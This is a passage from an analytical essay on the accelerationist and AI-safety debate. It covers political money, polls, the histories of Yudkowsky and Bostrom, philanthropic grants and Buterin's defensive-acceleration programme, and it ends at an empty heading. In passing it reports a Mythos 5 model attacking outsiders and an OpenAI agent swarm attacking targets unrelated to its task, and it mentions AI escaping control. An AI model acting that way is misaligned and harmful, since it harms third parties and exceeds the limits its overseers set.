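Some people who aren't accelerationists also distrust Anthropic. In the conservative *National Review*, Terry (2026) noted the "chilly reception" of Amodei's plan outside the company, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. On the left, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump was foolish to say that AI needed no regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Someone who fears regulatory capture can therefore want stricter rules, as long as the companies don't write them.

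### The accusers' money

Andreessen advised readers to judge the people who build AI by "their actions, not their words", and the same advice applies to investors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers and a few individuals, including Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, Sam Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Much of it went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

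That total includes money from both sides of the fight. The largest network, Leading the Future, has backing from Andreessen's firm and from people close to OpenAI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's purpose as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who promoted them. A rival network, Public First, supports AI rules, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

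The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to The Intercept's analysis, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written an AI bill in the New York legislature. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules.

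The accusers thus fit the self-interested pattern at least as well as the people they accuse. Investors in AI companies are paying to defeat rules that would cost those companies money. If a researcher counts as a Bootlegger because of her salary, a venture capitalist should count as one because of his investments. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the advocacy group Revolving Door Project, says that Sacks has extensive AI investments and accuses him of steering policy to benefit the industry.

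The motives of OpenAI's leaders are the hardest to judge. On the day Amodei published his plan, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. Yet Brockman has been one of the main donors to the network that fights state rules. He can reconcile the two by saying he wants one national law instead of fifty state laws. But by early December there was no national law, and the money had already gone to fighting state laws.

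### When is a motive evidence?

A motive explains why someone makes a claim, while a reason bears on whether the claim is true. Amodei could be right that AI is dangerous even if he wants to ruin start-ups, and Andreessen could be right that AI rules would do more harm than good even if he wants only to enrich his investors.

Motives become evidence when people have to take someone's word. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released, VandeHei and Allen write, and outsiders cannot test those models. How far a warning from a lab should move a listener depends on the ratio

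P(warning, if the danger is real) / P(warning, if it is not)

Suppose a lab would issue a warning 80% of the time whether or not the danger is real, because alarm makes its product look powerful. A listener who put the danger at 10% should leave her estimate there. She should not lower it, though people often do when they learn that a speaker has something to gain. Now suppose that warnings drive customers away, so the lab would issue one 80% of the time if the danger were real but only 20% of the time if it were not. The warning is then four times as likely if the danger is real, and her estimate should rise from 10% to about 31%. The percentages are only illustrative, but the example shows why a warning that hurts a lab's business deserves more trust than one that helps it.

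Anthropic's six-week delay is a sacrifice of this kind, though a small one. Resigning from a well-paid job is another. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation in September was "orchestrated". If so, it would be much weaker evidence.

A claimant's motives matter far less when other people can check the claim. The UK AI Security Institute does not sell AI models, and its finding that Mythos 5 attacked outsiders does not depend on Anthropic's honesty. Amodei's September essay also relied on an incident at OpenAI, investigated by METR, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. Critics can dispute what such incidents imply without considering who profits from them.

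Knowing a company's motive is most useful when reading a draft law it wrote, because the motive suggests which clauses to check first. In Anthropic's draft, those clauses covered the threshold for a frontier model, the payment of evaluators and the list of state laws it would override. Critics found problems with all three.

### The "decel president" and the voters

The accelerationists' vocabulary served them poorly in politics. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applied "decel", e/acc's favourite insult, to the president many e/acc supporters had helped elect. The news site compared their choice to shooting off their own toes one by one.

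Trump's position is nearly the reverse of the AI exception. There is a good case that the label fits his record on technology in general. His administration has proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, halted work on offshore wind farms and taxed imported equipment. But the label doesn't fit his record on AI, because he has refused to slow AI down for fear of losing to China.

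Sacks avoided the movement's slang when he spoke to a general audience. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. By then, the heads of the largest AI companies were hard to dismiss as decels. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but two months later VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

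The super PACs also became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes them changing tactics after a backlash from both parties. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, though Leading the Future still had $34 million in cash. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed lost in November, including the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest general election bet. Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it had spent money against that side, and candidates lose for many reasons besides AI.

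Polls are better evidence of what the public thinks. In September 2026 the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked American adults about the pace of AI development. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, give the results:

| AI is developing | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Too fast | 64% |
| At about the right pace | 27% |
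| Too slowly | 8% |

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that worry about the speed of AI development crossed party lines and that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Few of these people own an AI company that could profit from regulation, so most of them are not Bootleggers.

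The poll doesn't show that they are right about the danger, or that they want a pause. About half also thought it highly important for the government to promote technological innovation, and people can say "too fast" for different reasons. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, which a ban on superintelligence would not prevent.

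## Have AI safety advocates turned against technology?

The charge of desertion, unlike the charge of regulatory capture, is about what AI safety advocates think of technology itself. According to the accusers, these advocates once hoped to speed up humanity's transformation, but lost their nerve and now want to stop the machines they used to dream about.

Peter Thiel makes the charge as a former insider. He was an early funder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky helped found in 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The "singularity" in its name is the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. In *'Technology Is at the Center'*, an interviewer for Reason described Thiel as an adviser to the institute and recalled that the second annual Singularity Summit was launched with a party for perhaps 100 guests at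 his San Francisco house.

Thiel gave his account of what went wrong in a speech to the Oxford Union, partly transcribed in the blog post *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023). Around 2003, he said, people had misgivings about biotechnology, rockets and nuclear power, but the story about AI was still "a positive utopian one", and Yudkowsky's institute wanted faster progress. By 2015 he felt that its people were no longer pushing AI as hard and that it had become an "escapist Burning Man camp". He said they had gone "from transhumanism to Luddite". As proof, he cited an April 2022 post in which Yudkowsky announced a new strategy, "Death with Dignity", because humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard. Yudkowsky published the post on April Fools' Day, but his pessimism was sincere.

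The blogger wondered whether a failure of nerve had caused the change. Thiel did not use that phrase, and he did not really explain the change. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Peter Thiel’s speech at Oxford Debating Union on technological stagnation* complained that he had offered no direct argument against AI risk. This is a serious gap, because changing one's mind is a failure of nerve only if the reasons for it are bad. Another commenter came closer to an argument, saying that engineers should keep building and deal with side effects along the way, as they always have, since nobody yet knows what the dangerous systems will look like.

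Thiel has some doubts of his own. In an August 2024 conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, excerpted in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), he said he disliked effective altruists and Luddites, but "I think this time around they are winning the arguments." He meant mostly that their story was more compelling to the public. But he also said that if the best future Silicon Valley could offer ended with humans going to the glue factory like old horses, he would probably want to become a Luddite too. He suggested that the long technological stagnation he complains about may have partly protected the world, which might have blown itself up if it had kept accelerating. He objected most firmly to global regulation of AI, which he thought sounded even worse than the danger.

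### From "as fast as possible" to a ban

Yudkowsky's early writing supports much of what Thiel remembers. In November 1996, when he was 17, Yudkowsky posted an online message, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), announcing an essay that contained an "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

Three years later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesigns itself until it is more intelligent. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He hoped to recruit rich believers in Silicon Valley and politicians who would not interfere. He wrote that supporters should resist attempts to regulate AI and "evade those regulations if they are successful", if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China. He has since reversed his position on AI, and now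 wants an international ban on superintelligence, enforced everywhere so that no project can avoid it by relocating.

But the *Plan* also warned about technology. Yudkowsky wrote that the technology most likely to wipe out the human race was nanotechnology, by which he meant tiny machines that could build things, including weapons, atom by atom. He wanted AI quickly in order to "outrace" it, because he thought a friendly superhuman intelligence could prevent a catastrophe that people might not be able to prevent themselves. So in 1999 he already welcomed most technology but thought one kind might kill everyone. The kind he fears most has since changed from nanotechnology to AI.

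Yudkowsky explained the change in *Raised in Technophilia* (2008). His father used to say that under the present system, the government would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a cheerful reply to people who predicted famine and feared nuclear power. He grew up thinking that scientists and engineers were the good guys, and that anyone who said "technology has risks as well as benefits" was either seeking applause or plotting to regulate something out of existence.

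Yudkowsky's doubts began in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about whether defences against nanotechnology would be easy to build. Other technophiles talked of impregnable walls of diamond. He replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, and that attack had been beating defence since 1945. He then noticed, for the first time, that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. But he rethought little, and took this as a new reason to run "full steam ahead on AI", as he had already planned. He decided only later that this was a mistake.

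The *Plan* confirms the most important part of Yudkowsky's account of his conversion, though people often make such accounts tidier than what happened. By 1999 he was worried about nanotechnology and offered AI as the cure. His explanation also reverses the charge, since he places the failure of nerve in his early optimism. He thinks he missed the danger at first because he was too attached to the benefits and had "flinched away from the thought of human extinction".

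Thiel's story doesn't fit the dates very well. In 2001 the institute published a book-length proposal by Yudkowsky for making AI friendly, and Thiel recalls that its people in the early 2000s expected to "work really hard" on the problem. By 2008 Yudkowsky had publicly renounced going full speed ahead. So what Thiel noticed in 2015 was not new. The larger change came around 2022, when Yudkowsky lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and moved from wanting safe AI first to wanting no superintelligence at all for now. Justen writes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Yudkowsky, the man most responsible for warning the world about extinction from AI, had also helped to launch Google DeepMind.

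Yudkowsky's views on technology in general have changed very little. In the 2008 essay he still thought he had been roughly right about who the enemies of progress were. He cited an estimate that the slowness of the US Food and Drug Administration prevents about 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful drugs and causes between 20,000 and 120,000 by delaying good ones. The range is wide and rests on a single source, but the reasoning is the same as Andreessen's about undiscovered cures. Thiel made the same complaint to Rogan, and blamed regulation for the lack of progress on dementia. Yudkowsky still champions several technologies, including augmenting human intelligence, which would also produce minds greater than any now alive, but by changing people instead of building machines.

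### Was Bostrom ever an accelerationist?

The charge of betrayal fits Nick Bostrom less well. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and he hoped that technology would give people longer lives and better minds. But almost from the start, he was also cataloguing ways technology could end the world. His 2002 paper on existential risks included nanotechnology and a badly programmed superintelligence. It recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangers of other technologies.

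A year later he considered whether superintelligence or nanotechnology, both dangerous, should come first, and chose superintelligence, much as Yudkowsky had in the *Plan*. He reasoned that superintelligence could help people survive nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. He therefore thought people should develop superintelligence with great care but as soon as possible. In 2026 he gave similar advice, to reach the capability quickly and then pause before using it widely.

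The best evidence that Bostrom soured on technology as a whole is his 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world". He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and humanity cannot put a ball back. The argument covers every future invention, not only AI, and it led him to discuss surveillance and world governance on a scale that would alarm most people. Thiel attacked the paper at Oxford, though a LessWrong commenter thought he had grossly misquoted it. Bostrom was asking what would follow *if* the urn held a black ball, and he did not recommend that people stop inventing. Still, anyone who takes the argument seriously has a reason to be nervous about research in general, well beyond the AI exception.

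Two famous men don't represent the movement well. Many people who now worry about AI came to the issue from global health or machine learning and never hoped for the singularity, so the charge of betrayal doesn't apply to them.

### What surveys can tell

The best direct evidence on a larger group comes from readers of LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* reports that 2,565 people took part. Of the 1,618 who answered a question about genetic engineering, 96% would consider having a child of theirs genetically modified for some reason. Asked about doing so to prevent an inherited disease, 86% said yes and another 13% said it would depend on the disease. In a 2018 Pew survey of American adults, 72% thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. The questions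 differ, so the comparison is rough, but these LessWrong readers were clearly open to biotechnology.

They were less keen to have themselves frozen after death. About 3% of the 1,654 who answered had signed up for cryonics or were finishing the paperwork, while 28% did not want to sign up. Many of the rest liked the idea but could not afford it, had no provider nearby or had not got round to it. In a 2021 survey of Scott Alexander's readers, 45% of about 2,550 people had no intention of signing up for cryonics or anything similar, and 17% had never thought about it or were unsure. Turning down cryonics is weak evidence of hostility to life extension, since a person can want a cure for ageing but doubt that anyone will ever revive a frozen brain.

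These figures are weak evidence about the views of AI safety advocates. The respondents chose to take part, and people who enjoy a community are more likely to fill in its survey. LessWrong readers are also not necessarily AI safety advocates. Robin Hanson, for example, helped to found the community and supports cryonics, but is much less worried about AI than Yudkowsky is. The survey also predates ChatGPT by six years, and most of the people who now campaign about AI did not take it.

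Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of AI safety researchers about nuclear power, genetic engineering and life extension. Surveys of effective altruists mostly cover their preferred causes, donations and demographics. PauseAI could easily poll its own members. But even a good survey would not settle whether anyone had turned against technology, because measuring a change in views requires asking similar people the same questions several years apart. Ideally, researchers would also ask AI engineers who are not worried about AI, to see whether the two groups differ on anything else.

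### Where the money goes

Grants are more reliable evidence of attitudes to technology than stated opinions. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, distributes money mainly for the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It began funding AI safety work in 2015, and the accusers often target it. When David Sacks attacked it in 2025, a spokesperson told Fortune that "technology and scientific progress have drastically improved human well-being", and that this was why so much of its work dealt with them. The spokesperson added that AI also had enormous potential but posed some unprecedented risks.

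Coefficient Giving's spending partly supports the claim. The amounts for growth, housing and science in the table below come from its *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025), and those for AI come from the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) by its chief executive, Alexander Berger.

| Purpose | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Housing reform | Almost $27 million | 2015 to early 2025 |
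| Faster science and innovation | Over $20 million | 2021 to early 2025 |
| Abundance and Growth Fund | At least $120 million | Three years from March 2025 |
| Technical AI safety | $46 million | 2024 |
| Technical AI safety | $157 million | 2025 |

The housing money went to groups that want cities to permit more building. One of them, Open New York, helped pass a zoning reform that the city expects to produce 80,000 extra homes over 15 years. The innovation money helped start the Institute for Progress, a think tank that looks for ways to speed up research. Coefficient also gave early support to Roots of Progress, which Jason Crawford founded to promote the study of progress. Parts of the fund's announcement read like Andreessen's own writing, including the complaint that "(even well-intentioned) governmental regulation" creates scarcity and slows progress. The fund's possible targets include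 clinical trial rules, permits for energy projects, and occupational licensing. Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe and a leading advocate of progress studies, contributed to the fund.

The sums for AI are bigger, however. Over three years, the growth fund averages at least $40 million a year, about a quarter of what Coefficient gave to technical AI safety in 2025. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation promised only half of the fund's money. The journalist Ben Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that a single AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, received a $36 million grant in November 2025. Technical safety research is an attempt to make a technology work properly, so it is odd to count it as spending against technology, as an accuser might. Money for campaigns to restrict AI would be a fairer figure to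 compare with the growth fund. In 2017 Open Philanthropy also promised $30 million to OpenAI, which a funder opposed to AI as such would not have done.

The grants show that one set of donors can support both growth and AI safety without feeling any contradiction, but not that the average safety researcher wants more housing or cheaper energy. Berger made the early housing grants himself when he ran the organisation's work on American policy, and in those years he doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. He and the people who backed AI safety were in different teams.

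Some effective altruists have wondered whether the growth fund was partly meant to win goodwill from people who favor abundance. This is conceivable, since Coefficient launched it after two years of attacks on AI safety advocates as enemies of progress. But the housing grants began in 2015, seven years before e/acc existed, when AI safety advocates had no such reputation to repair.

Effective altruists do support progress, but for a different reason from people in the progress movement, which may be why the accusers distrust them. A contributor to Asterisk describes effective altruism as working from the top down. Its followers start by asking how to do the most good for anyone, anywhere and at any time, and arrive at preventing extinction. People in the progress movement start from history. They see that the last few centuries brought the greatest improvement ever in human life, and want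 it to continue. An effective altruist's enthusiasm for technology therefore depends on judging that it still does more good than harm, and such conditional support may well seem cold to someone who regards progress as a cause to be loyal to.

### Mowshowitz's reply

In December 2023, a few weeks after the crisis at OpenAI, accelerationists were asking everyone on Twitter to choose between e/acc and "decel". Zvi Mowshowitz made the best-known reply to the "decel" label, writing that they were applying it to "mostly a 95th+ percentile pro-technology group". When the investor Vinod Khosla joined in, Mowshowitz answered that he, Yudkowsky and almost everyone else worried about extinction from AI were, like Khosla, in the 99th percentile of support for nuclear power, and favoured most other technologies.

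He based the percentiles on impressions rather than a survey, and "almost everyone" is a strong claim about a group that nobody has polled on nuclear power. The description is accurate for Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz, and plausible for LessWrong readers in 2016, at least on genetic engineering. It is less likely to hold for people who have joined since 2023 because they saw a frightening interview or lost work to a chatbot.

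Mowshowitz also argued that the accelerationists were making a tactical mistake by attacking their natural allies, libertarian types who agreed with them about nearly everything but had noticed a few particular problems. He warned that the public outside Silicon Valley liked technology much less and might be quite happy to choose "decel". The Associated Press poll of September 2026 suggests he was right about the public. Mowshowitz said he had tried to offer a trade, and regretted that people he wanted to speak up on other issues were focusing on the one where he thought they were most wrong.

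### Does one exception outweigh the rest?

An accelerationist can accept that AI safety advocates support other technologies and still be unimpressed. If AI is going to produce most future inventions, supporting every technology except AI does little for progress, just as a politician who supports every kind of construction except housing does little to relieve a housing shortage.

The arithmetic depends on AI's share of future progress. Call the share *s*, and suppose a policy cuts AI's contribution by a fraction *c*. To keep progress as a whole at its old pace, everything else would have to speed up by

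*s* × *c* / (1 − *s*)

If AI would account for a tenth of progress and the policy halves that, the rest has to go about 6% faster to compensate, which reforms to housing, energy and drug approval might achieve. If AI would account for half, the rest has to go 50% faster. If it would account for nine-tenths, the rest has to go five and a half times as fast, which zoning reform will not achieve. Barnett's view is close to the last case, since he expects AI to drive most innovation. The view of safety advocates who expect very powerful superintelligence should be close to it too, so they cannot easily answer that AI is only one technology among many.

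Safety advocates can answer that the politician's reasons matter. Suppose he opposes new housing because the only concrete on sale crumbles after a year, and he is paying chemists to find a better mix. If he is right about the concrete and would start building once the chemists succeeded, he is on the side of people who want homes. Yudkowsky's history suggests that he would support building AI once the safety problem was solved, since he spent years planning for a good singularity before deciding that nobody knew how to bring one about. But an exception with no end date is hard to distinguish in practice from opposition, and the formula measures a policy's effect on progress, regardless of how its supporters feel about technology.

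The accusers also reply that political alliances could turn the movement against technology. Restricting AI takes votes, and many of those votes belong to people who dislike technology or the firms that sell it. Justen, who works for a journalism organisation that Coefficient Giving funds, notes that Steve Bannon, the nationalist former adviser to Donald Trump, and Elizabeth Warren, the progressive senator, ended up on the same side of an AI bill. Neither of them came to the subject from transhumanism. A campaigner who needs the support of people fighting a data centre may stop mentioning that she supports nuclear power. Newcomers then hear only the warnings, and after some years the movement may consist mostly of people who never shared the earlier enthusiasm for technology, even if no individual has changed her mind.

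AI safety advocates sometimes keep quiet about their hopes for technology because bringing up immortality or the settlement of other galaxies in a meeting with a senator's staff would make them look strange. Outsiders can't easily tell this silence from a loss of hope. The silence could also lead to a real loss of hope if the next generation of advocates learns the subject from briefing papers that leave those hopes out.

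The funders have shown little sign of such a drift so far. Coefficient expanded its work on growth in the same year that it more than tripled its spending on technical AI safety. There are no figures for ordinary members of campaign groups. Coalitions can change accelerationists too, and many of them now defend a president whose record on technologies other than AI looks decelerationist.

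## Can a techno-optimist favour caution about AI?

Some people who worry about AI are open about their hopes for technology, and have published programmes for what society should build as well as what it should delay. Accelerationists have objections to all of these programmes.

### Which technology should come first?

Nick Bostrom's principle of differential technological development concerns the order in which technologies arrive. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he conjectured that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. If so, refusing to invent something only postpones it. But the order matters, because a dangerous technology does less harm if a defence against it already exists.

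Suppose a technology brings a yearly risk of catastrophe *h* from the day it arrives until a defence arrives *g* years later. The chance of a catastrophe in that gap is 1 − e^(−*hg*). The table gives this chance when *h* is 1%.

| Policy | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | Year 10 | Year 30 | 18% |
| Double the speed of all technology | Year 5 | Year 15 | 9.5% |
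| Double the speed of the defence only | Year 10 | Year 15 | 4.9% |
| Delay the danger by 20 years | Year 30 | Year 30 | 0% |

Doubling the speed of all technological development nearly halves the risk, which supports the accelerationists. Speeding up only defensive technology lowers the risk even more, without slowing anything down. So a techno-optimist can care about the order in which technologies arrive without wanting less technology.

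Accelerationists object that nobody knows the right order in which to develop technologies, and the history of the idea supports them. The nanotechnology that Bostrom and Yudkowsky once wanted superintelligence to guard against has not arrived, and Yudkowsky now wants to ban superintelligence.

Bostrom himself pointed out a further difficulty, technology coupling, in which work on one technology can lead to another. For instance, scientists who try to copy a human brain into a computer might learn enough to build a brain-like AI that is more dangerous than the copy. Similarly, alignment researchers who hoped to make AI safer helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. OpenAI then used the method to build ChatGPT, which set off a commercial race.

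### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto, Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) turned the idea into a broader programme called d/acc. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin describes d/acc to effective altruists as a "re-branding" of differential technology development, with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values, and to followers of e/acc as a more selective version of their movement. He thanked both Nate Soares and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm, for comments.

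The essay begins with the benefits of technology. Buterin thinks that even a decade of delay would be extremely harmful, and that American drug regulators are far too cautious. But he denies that a "techno-capital machine" solves problems by itself. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap after decades of concern about the climate persuaded governments and companies to pay for research.

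Buterin's two main fears about AI are that a superintelligent AI could escape human control and kill everyone, and that a few people could use AI to control everyone else. Dictators have always needed human soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse to obey, but a dictator with robot soldiers and automated surveillance would not need them. He therefore dislikes plans to save the world by giving a small group "extreme and opaque power".

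He prefers to change the balance between offence and defence. A technology favours offence if it helps people act against others' interests, and defence if it helps people resist such acts, preferably without relying on a powerful central authority. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive with a weak central government. The example is suggestive at best, since mountainous Afghanistan has fared worse than the flat Netherlands.

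Buterin divides defensive technology into four kinds:

| Kind | What it defends against | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War and broken supply chains | Satellite internet, missile defence, self-sufficient settlements |
| Biological | Natural and artificial diseases | Clean air, rapid tests, vaccines |
| Cyber | Attackers whom everyone can recognise | Secure phone chips, hardened operating systems, cryptography |
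| Information | Falsehoods and scams, where people may disagree about who is at fault | Community Notes, prediction markets, fraud warnings |

Buterin also has a practical reason for preferring defence to punishment. While advising a crowdfunding scheme for public goods, he proposed letting people pay to *reduce* a project's funding if they thought it harmful. Many participants hated this. He concluded that groups without a central authority find it much harder to respond to harm than to reward good work. Better defences mean these groups have to respond to harm less often. Faster vaccines, for example, give them less reason to punish people who spread a disease.

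### How much would clean air protect?

Balvi, a fund that Buterin supports, has paid for work on air filters and on far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that kills germs but hardly penetrates human skin. Engineers often use the Wells–Riley equation to estimate how much clean air helps. If one person in a room is infectious, each of the others has a chance of infection of

*P* = 1 − e^(−*qpt*/*Q*)

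Here *q* is the number of infectious doses the sick person gives off per hour, *p* is how much air each person breathes per hour, *t* is how many hours they spend together, and *Q* is how much clean air the room receives per hour.

In this example, a sick child spends four hours in a 200-cubic-metre classroom with 20 others. Each child breathes half a cubic metre of air an hour, and the sick child gives off 25 doses of the virus an hour. The table shows how many of the 20 would catch the virus on average, and how many would catch one ten times as contagious.

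| Air changes per hour | Original virus | Ten times as contagious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 18.4 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

Good filters can provide the equivalent of six air changes an hour. Far-UVC may do much better. In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues tested it on airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber, and it had the same effect as 184 air changes an hour. But the lamps produce a little ozone, so the room still needs some ventilation.

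This protection works without identifying the virus or knowing who released it, and people in the room don't have to change their behaviour. But the equation is for well-mixed air, so it understates the danger to two people talking face to face. Clean air does nothing against diseases that spread through mosquitoes, food or sex. The equipment also has to be in most of the places where people catch a disease. If each patient would otherwise infect four people, and half of those infections happen in homes without the equipment, perfect air everywhere else still leaves two infections per patient, and the epidemic grows.

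Clean air would help if someone used AI to design an airborne virus, and it would be useful even if nobody did. But it would not protect against an AI that took over by other means.

### Can anyone pick the defensive technologies?

Accelerationists argue that nobody can sort inventions into offence and defence beforehand, and many inventions do serve both. A program that finds flaws in software helps owners repair them and thieves exploit them. Even purely defensive weapons can help an attacker. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences partly because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first.

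Buterin accepts that some technologies are both offensive and defensive, but argues that the distinction is still useful, just as the idea of freedom is useful even though people disagree about what counts as freedom. That answer is good enough for deciding what to fund. A government that pays for air filters that turn out not to help much has wasted some money, but it does much more harm if it bans a technology that would have cured a disease. The difficulty of classifying technologies is therefore a much stronger objection to slowing supposedly offensive ones than to speeding up defensive ones.

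Investors have begun to pick defensive technologies too. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed Buterin, advertised a programme that covered 12 weeks of living expenses for people starting such businesses, in return for an option to invest $250,000. But a business needs paying customers, and preventing an epidemic mostly benefits people who never paid for it. Buterin says that maximising profit will not lead to the right technologies. His approach therefore needs public money, philanthropy or developers who will turn down more profitable work.

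### What would d/acc do about superintelligence?

After describing all these defences, Buterin admits that they leave out "the big elephant in the room", superintelligent AI. He objects to two common proposals for handling it. A single international project to build superintelligence could become a world government. Many competing projects might keep one another in check, but he expects the strongest AI to pull ahead by improving itself.

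Buterin tested opinion on the first proposal with nine polls on three social media platforms. He asked whether people would rather delay advanced AI by ten years or give one group, such as a company, a government or an international body, a monopoly on it. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. The polls were small and mostly reached his followers, who are probably more suspicious of central power than most people. They also offered only two choices, so they give little evidence of how many people want a delay when monopoly is not the alternative.

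Buterin's long-term hope is for people to merge with AI, first through tools that keep a person involved at every step, then through brain-computer interfaces, and perhaps eventually by uploading minds to computers. He thinks this gives AI developers something to build, whereas safety advocates mostly tell them to stop. But brain implants develop more slowly than AI, because they need surgery and years of medical trials, while a company can copy a new AI model in minutes. The plan therefore probably requires delaying AI.

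Buterin's sequel of January 2025 was more specific about how to get one. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025) reported that he proposed legal liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI. If liability proved too weak, he proposed a worldwide "soft pause" that could cut available computing power by 90–99% for a critical period of a year or two. Large AI chips would need fresh approval every week from three international bodies. The approval would cover every chip or none, so nobody could shut down a rival's chips and keep their own running.

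Better algorithms would gradually undo such a cut. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months. At that rate, developers would make up for a 90% cut in a little over two years and a 99% cut in about four and a half. They would probably take longer with fewer chips for experiments, so these figures make a pause of a year or two plausible.

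The soft pause is also open to the accelerationists' objection that slowing AI requires central power. Buterin's all-or-nothing rule prevents favouritism, but any one of the three bodies could shut down the world's AI by withholding its approval. Governments would also have to find hidden chips. According to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), the technical tools for checking what AI chips are doing are not ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could reopen for permitted work. These tools are a good candidate for defensive technology because they would make a slowdown less intrusive.

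### Buterin and Verdon

Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, in March 2026 on a podcast from Andreessen's firm. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* summarises the disagreement as whether to accelerate progress as quickly as possible or more carefully, to avoid losing control or concentrating power. The two men spent about 18 minutes on open-source software, open hardware and AI that people run themselves, and eight on whether to slow AI down.

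Verdon and Buterin both fear concentrated power and favour open source. According to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Verdon argued that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation can concentrate it, while Buterin compared one actor's control of frontier AI to a nuclear monopoly.

Buterin's experience with Ethereum bears on this dispute. One program, Prysm, once ran more than 70% of the computers that secure the network, so a fault in it could have brought down most of them together. Its share had fallen below 45% by 2023. Buterin stresses that this took deliberate, coordinated effort and that many markets tend towards monopoly when left alone. Verdon could reply that Ethereum's users managed it without a government. Those users could also switch programs easily, whereas challenging the leading AI labs takes billions of dollars' worth of chips.

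### Is safety a product of progress?

In *Towards a Philosophy of Safety* (2022), Jason Crawford of Roots of Progress argues that safety is one of the goals of progress and that people have to work for it. He rejects the idea that society has to trade progress for safety. Technology has protected people from famine, fire and disease, and people can also make technology itself safer.

Cars are a good example. In 1921 about 24 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove, and by 2019 the figure was just over one. Seat belts, better roads and better emergency medicine all helped. Annual deaths still rose from about 13,000 to 36,000 because Americans were driving so much more.

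An accelerationist can accept all this and still conclude that nobody needs to slow down, because further progress will bring safety. But much of the improvement in cars came from studying crashes, and some from federal safety standards that carmakers had resisted. People could learn from each crash because almost everyone survived it. Crawford's argument supports putting many more engineers to work on AI safety, but we can't infer from the history of cars that they will finish in time.

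### Amodei's compressed century

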